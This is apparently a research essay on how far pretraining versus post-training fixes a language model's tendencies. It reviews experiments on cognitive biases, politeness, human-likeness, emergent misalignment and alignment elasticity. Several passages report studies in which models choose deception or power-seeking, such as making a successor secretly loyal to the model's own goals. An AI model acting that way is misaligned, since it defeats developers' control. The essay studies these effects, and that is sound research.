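A simple formula makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose a tendency starts at x₀, current rewards favor a level r, and learning closes a fraction k of the remaining gap in each period. After t periods the tendency is:

x = r + (x₀ − r) × (1 − k)^t

Suppose parents have raised a child's tidiness to 80, but the child would settle at 50 if left to their own preferences. If a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year after the child leaves home, tidiness will be about 54 twenty years later, and nearly all of the parents' 30-point effect will be gone.

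A deployed model usually has no comparable period of later learning. Users can steer it within a conversation, but it does not edit its weights as it works. Byrnes notes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that there is no reinforcement-learning reward in deployment, apart perhaps from occasional trials and user ratings. In the formula, k is then zero, so a tendency that post-training has brought to 80 stays at 80. Byrnes's explanation for why childhood learning fades therefore doesn't apply.

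It would apply if developers trained the model further, and the result would depend on what the new training rewarded. Suppose post-training has made a model polite, and a later stage rewards it only for solving programming problems. If politeness lowers the score, it should fade. If politeness doesn't affect the score, the new reward doesn't discourage it, although it may drift as other things change. If developers keep rewarding politeness, it should last. People differ from models because their innate rewards stay with them wherever they go.

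Tendencies from pretraining would fade in the same way. Two base models that start 20 points apart would be about 2.4 points apart after 20 periods of the same further training at the same rate. The formula is the same whether a tendency came from pretraining or post-training, so Byrnes's account gives no reason to expect the effects of pretraining to outlast those of post-training.

It may even reverse the comparison. On his account, genes work largely by setting the reward function, and in a language model the developers choose the reward and apply it in post-training. Pope and Belrose say that "we are the innate reward system" for AI. Byrnes replied that he wasn't sure what this means even for language models. He also pointed out that the reward in RLHF approximates the preferences of adults, which differ from innate drives. An adult's sense of humor, for example, has little in common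 with the hormones and brain signals that make a baby laugh.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes an innate "Approval Reward" that plays a large part in human social life and morality, and he says today's language models have something like it. This might affect how a deployed model behaves, but as long as the weights stay fixed, it can't keep reshaping the model as innate rewards keep reshaping a person.

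The formula also assumes that further training affects every tendency, but reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does. If post-training makes some behavior so rare that the model never produces it again, later rewards can't bring it back. Early training could therefore have lasting effects on rare behaviors even when common ones keep changing. One commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar point about people, who may not live long enough to try every way of living they would find rewarding.

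Pretraining could still be harder to undo if the habits a model acquires from so much text have a smaller k than those from post-training. Byrnes's view that most of a model's inclinations come from pretraining might be correct for that reason. But k depends on how neural networks learn, so researchers have to measure it in models and can't infer it from studies of twins or adopted children.

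## Experiments that separate pretraining from post-training

Researchers can run a cleaner adoption study on language models than on children. They can copy a base model, give each copy different post-training, and give the same post-training to other base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this cross-tuning.

Comparing finished models with one another, as twin and adoption studies compare people, shows what share of the variation among them comes from pretraining or post-training. To see how far post-training has moved a particular model, researchers can compare it with the same model before post-training. Only further training can show whether the change persists.

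### Two base models and two sets of instructions

Itzhak and colleagues wanted to find out where language models get their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. They used two base models with open training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have about 7 and 11 billion weights. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, a collection of single questions and answers covering more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset separately, using three random seeds per combination, which made 12 models. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that tuning adds, so comparing models that differ only in their seed shows how much the results vary by chance.

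Each test of bias uses two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, the undue influence of a number mentioned earlier, the plain version asks a manager how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A model's score is positive if its answers shift in the direction of the human bias, negative if they shift the other way, and near zero if they don't shift consistently. Each model gets 32 scores, one for each bias.

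If biases come mostly from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar lists. Itzhak and colleagues checked this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when models are about as close to the other group as to their own.

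| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| By base model | .104 |
| By instruction dataset | .028 |
| At random | .014 |

Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. A clustering algorithm with no information about the models' origins also did no better than .104 when it chose its own groups. Using more detailed scores, it sorted the models by base with only two exceptions.

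Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But when models were grouped by their pretrained base, the silhouette score was low (.104), meaning that models with different bases were on average only about 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same base.

We can also use the published scores of the 12 models to divide the variance roughly as a twin study would. The next table sums the variance over all 32 biases. Two groups of six models would differ somewhat because of their seeds even if the base models made no difference, so in the last column we subtract the amount expected from chance (a twelfth of the variance between seeds) from each of the first three rows.

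| Source of the differences | Share of variance | After allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 12% |
| Instruction dataset | 13% | 6% |
| Particular pairing of base and dataset | 11% | 4% |
| Random seed | 56% | 78% |

The base model accounts for about twice as much of the variance as the dataset, which supports Itzhak and colleagues' ranking. But most of the variance comes from the seed, the counterpart of the nonshared environment. These shares are rough because there are only 12 models.

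The answer also depends a good deal on the bias. The next table shows average scores over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (swayed by how a choice is worded) | .52 | .47 | .13 | .11 |
| Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) | −.20 | −.23 | .08 | .10 |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | .19 | −.09 | .17 | −.02 |

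The first two biases follow the base model and the third follows the dataset. Itzhak and colleagues included belief bias partly because the developers' tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored in opposite directions on it, so it isn't a typical example.

OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, not only in pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. The silhouette score was .096 when the models were grouped by base model, .014 when grouped by dataset and about zero when grouped at random. The replication is useful because the other groups had tuned all of the weights, while Itzhak and colleagues had trained only a small set of added ones. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split could not reach the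 usual 5% threshold for significance.

#### How far tuning moved the same models

Before any tuning, OLMo scored .04 on belief bias and T5 scored −.03. After their developers tuned them, OLMo scored −.32 and T5 scored .50. The gap grew from .07 to .82, so most of it appeared during tuning, even though the base model predicted the direction of each model's change.

Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a "latent bias" that a model acquires in pretraining and that tuning reveals. But on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, the untuned models got 28.6% and 23.0% right, about what they would get by guessing. A model that can't yet follow a multiple-choice question will show no consistent bias, whatever its tendencies are, so T5's jump to .50 may partly reflect its learning to answer questions at all.

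The 12 cross-tuned models moved less, averaging −.21 on belief bias when built on OLMo and .09 when built on T5. Itzhak and colleagues had cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to save computing time, which may be why their T5 models fell so far short of .50. Their variance shares therefore reflect lighter post-training than T5's developers used, and heavier tuning might have given the dataset a larger share. They also tested only instruction tuning, not RLHF.

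### Politeness during preference training

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured models repeatedly during training on human preferences. They used a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In the scenario they tested, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The speaker privately thinks the cake deserves, say, one star out of five, and has to reply with one of four descriptions or its negation. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something indirect, such as that the cake was not amazing.

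In this theory, a speaker gives each possible reply a value:

value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is how well the reply conveys the speaker's true opinion, kindness is how good it makes the listener feel, and impression is how well it conveys the motives the speaker wants to appear to have. The speaker usually chooses a reply with a high value, though not always the highest. Researchers estimate the three weights from many such choices. They also estimate a fourth number, the balance of motives the speaker wants to project, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

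Murthy and colleagues started with two models of similar size, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They trained each model with every pairing of two preference datasets and two training methods, for eight combinations in total. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF emphasizes being helpful and harmless. With the PPO method, the model writes answers and a separate reward model scores them, while with DPO the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

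Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. As expected, both models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF. But Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on impression, with every combination of data and method that Murthy and colleagues used.

This evidence is mostly about variation between models, and partly about change during training. It is weaker evidence for the influence of pretraining than it first appears, because the developers of both starting models had already instruction-tuned them. Qwen's preference for information could come from that earlier tuning. Murthy and colleagues also further tuned every model on the preferred answers before the preference training, which they note may have reduced the differences.

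One of their results points the other way. Under PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended up with a projected balance of around .7. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. The same reward model scored every answer in the PPO runs, which may be why the models converged on this measure.

The reward in RLHF may not be independent of pretraining, though. Murthy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Brian Christian and others that traced biases in reward models' values to the pretrained models developers built them from. Developers choose the reward, but if they compute it with a reward model, some of its biases come from that model's pretraining.

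### How far post-training moves a model from its base

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares post-trained models with the base models they came from. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses by about 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers gave a model the transcript of a session and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person did next. A higher probability counted as more human-like.

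In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Predictions worsened by an average of .11 standard deviations after instruction tuning, .14 after training in step-by-step reasoning and .07 after training on images. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers than people do, which could explain some of the decline but not all of it. Their single most likely answer also matched people's choices less often than before, which reduced variety alone would not cause.

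These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they measure only how far post-training moved the models away from people on average. A post-trained model could answer very differently from its base model and still predict people equally well, if its gains in some experiments offset its losses in others.

The loss has grown across successive versions of the instruction-tuned Qwen models, from .02 in version 2 to .04 in version 2.5, .13 in version 3 and .16 in version 3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people. Post-training may therefore move models further today than it did when Itzhak and colleagues studied it, so I am reluctant to apply their variance shares to current models.

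The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human habits of thought from text, including the mistakes, and that reasoning training replaces these habits with correct answers. They cite earlier work in which human-like biases faded in models with more post-training. Itzhak and colleagues found earlier that instruction tuning strengthens such biases. Both findings can be true, because training on human-written answers may teach human errors, while training that rewards only correct answers should remove them.

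Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. Fine-tuning improved its predictions of people by .28 standard deviations on tasks it had not been trained on, a gain two to four times as large as the average losses from the usual kinds of post-training. Later training can therefore make a model more human-like as well as less, depending on what the training rewards.

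#### Reducing particular failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well brief post-training designed by AI agents can stop specific kinds of bad behavior. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods for small open models. They worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. Each attempt could use only about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

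For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another one hidden. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untreated model on the hidden one. The improvements held up when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of one, three or five turns meant to provoke bad behavior, the treated models did better for almost every failure. They did not become significantly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

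This is evidence that training can change a starting model, and it shows that the change can extend to situations the training did not cover. But many of the starting models had already been through some post-training, so those comparisons are not with a base model. The improvements were also partial: in two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score. These figures are probably a little high because each is the best of many noisy attempts.

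When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The benchmarks for each failure therefore test it in different ways. Those for jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model comply with harmful requests, include role-play, rewording and strings of odd characters.

Most of the methods also relied on what the model could already do. About 74% trained the model on its own outputs, and the rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model. To reduce sycophancy, nearly all the methods had the model produce answers that did not give in to the user and then trained it on them. The model could already give honest answers, and training made them more likely. In that sense, the change depended on earlier training, even though half an hour of further training produced it.

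In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of the usual program. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after full training. Open post-training programs have used between 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons of answers. The result covers only those ten failures, and the researchers used the same audit to choose the data and to measure improvement, so 65% may overstate how the model would score on a new audit.

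#### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model much more broadly than the training data would suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an otherwise well-behaved model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misaligned in general, meaning that it acts against what its developers and users want. This is called emergent misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that other researchers have since seen it in realistic post-training, not only in artificial demonstrations.

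This is a striking change from the model's state before the fine-tuning. The broad effect suggests that the fine-tuning changed something the model uses across many situations. If post-training only taught separate answers to separate kinds of question, bad examples for one kind of question should have affected only the answers to that kind.

The same finding partly supports the view that post-training is shallow. A small amount of fine-tuning undid the good behavior that earlier post-training had produced, so the earlier post-training was fragile. But the fine-tuning was also post-training, and it had a large effect. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by changing the pretraining text, as described below, but this did not work.

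The finding may be compatible with the single-benchmark experiments, in which Chen and colleagues saw improvements fail to spread, because the two concern different kinds of training. The spread of a narrow bad example is no reason to expect a narrow good one to spread. Well-behaved models already give good answers to most questions, so another good example may do little to change how they behave elsewhere. An unsafe example is out of character and may shift the model toward a different character altogether. This is a guess, but it would explain the asymmetry.

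### Changing the pretraining text about AI

Tice and colleagues instead changed pretraining and kept post-training the same. Web text, from science fiction to technical papers, contains a great deal about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way, and then do so itself when it plays the assistant.

To test this, they trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents about AI, about 9% of the text. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, such as news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one version the AI chooses badly, and in the other it considers the bad option but chooses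 well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of the table but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text about AI | Bad choices, scenarios like the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
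|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

These figures are for base models. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing existing discussion, and adding bad examples had little effect, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

All four models then received the same post-training, which used about 2.15 million instruction-tuning conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one with ordinary pretraining still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap between these two models was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after, so about 70% of it remained. This is direct evidence that an effect of pretraining can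 persist through post-training, which Itzhak and colleagues could only infer from finished models.

But post-training had little chance to close the gap, because its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch also explains why the model with good examples became slightly worse during post-training in some comparisons. A developer who wanted to reduce these behaviors would use examples of them, as Chen and colleagues did. The experiment therefore shows what happens when post-training mostly ignores a tendency. In people too, a trained-in tendency would probably survive if nobody tried to change it.

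The effect of the bad examples did not persist in the same way. After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI made fewer bad choices than the one with ordinary pretraining, even though it had started out worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on clear examples of bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target that behavior. If that is right, predicting a finished model's behavior from its base model also requires knowing how the base model will respond to post-training.

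The timing of the documents also mattered less than we might expect. The researchers gave one model good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, using about 500 million tokens of invented text. After post-training, it made bad choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model that had received such text throughout. Among base models, adding the text late had a larger effect than adding it throughout. Instruction tuning used about 4 billion tokens, eight times as many as the late documents, and still did not remove their effect. Their influence therefore can't come from being early or from sheer quantity. It probably comes from their being about the behavior in question, which the later training mostly was not.

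Each model took about 20,000 hours to train on a high-end processor, so the study includes only one of each kind. Having one of each is a concern because seeds accounted for over half of the variance among the 12 cross-tuned models, although that result came from tuning rather than pretraining, and a gap of 25 points is large. The models are also far smaller than current commercial ones, and a choice between two written options is a poor guide to what a model would do if it could act.

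### Drift back toward pretraining

The effects of post-training could also fade. Ji and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models resist further training and tend to revert toward the behavior they learned in pretraining, which is called alignment elasticity. According to Tice and colleagues, the evidence also suggests that this pull toward pretraining grows stronger with larger models and more pretraining data.

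Ji and colleagues measured persistence and provide the best support for the idea that post-training is shallower than pretraining. Later fine-tuning can weaken the safety behavior that earlier post-training produced. A simple theory in which training changes only the tendencies it rewards or penalizes does not predict this drift.

The comparison with parenting is closer here than in the other experiments, because parents' influence on some traits also fades after children leave home. But a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so its behavior would drift only if someone trained it again, and a developer could include the desired behavior in that training.

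A drift back toward pretrained behavior would also be less of a problem if that behavior were good, which is part of the case for changing the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues found that their models' good tendencies survived harmless further tuning. They did not test whether those tendencies survive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which large developers now use routinely. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.
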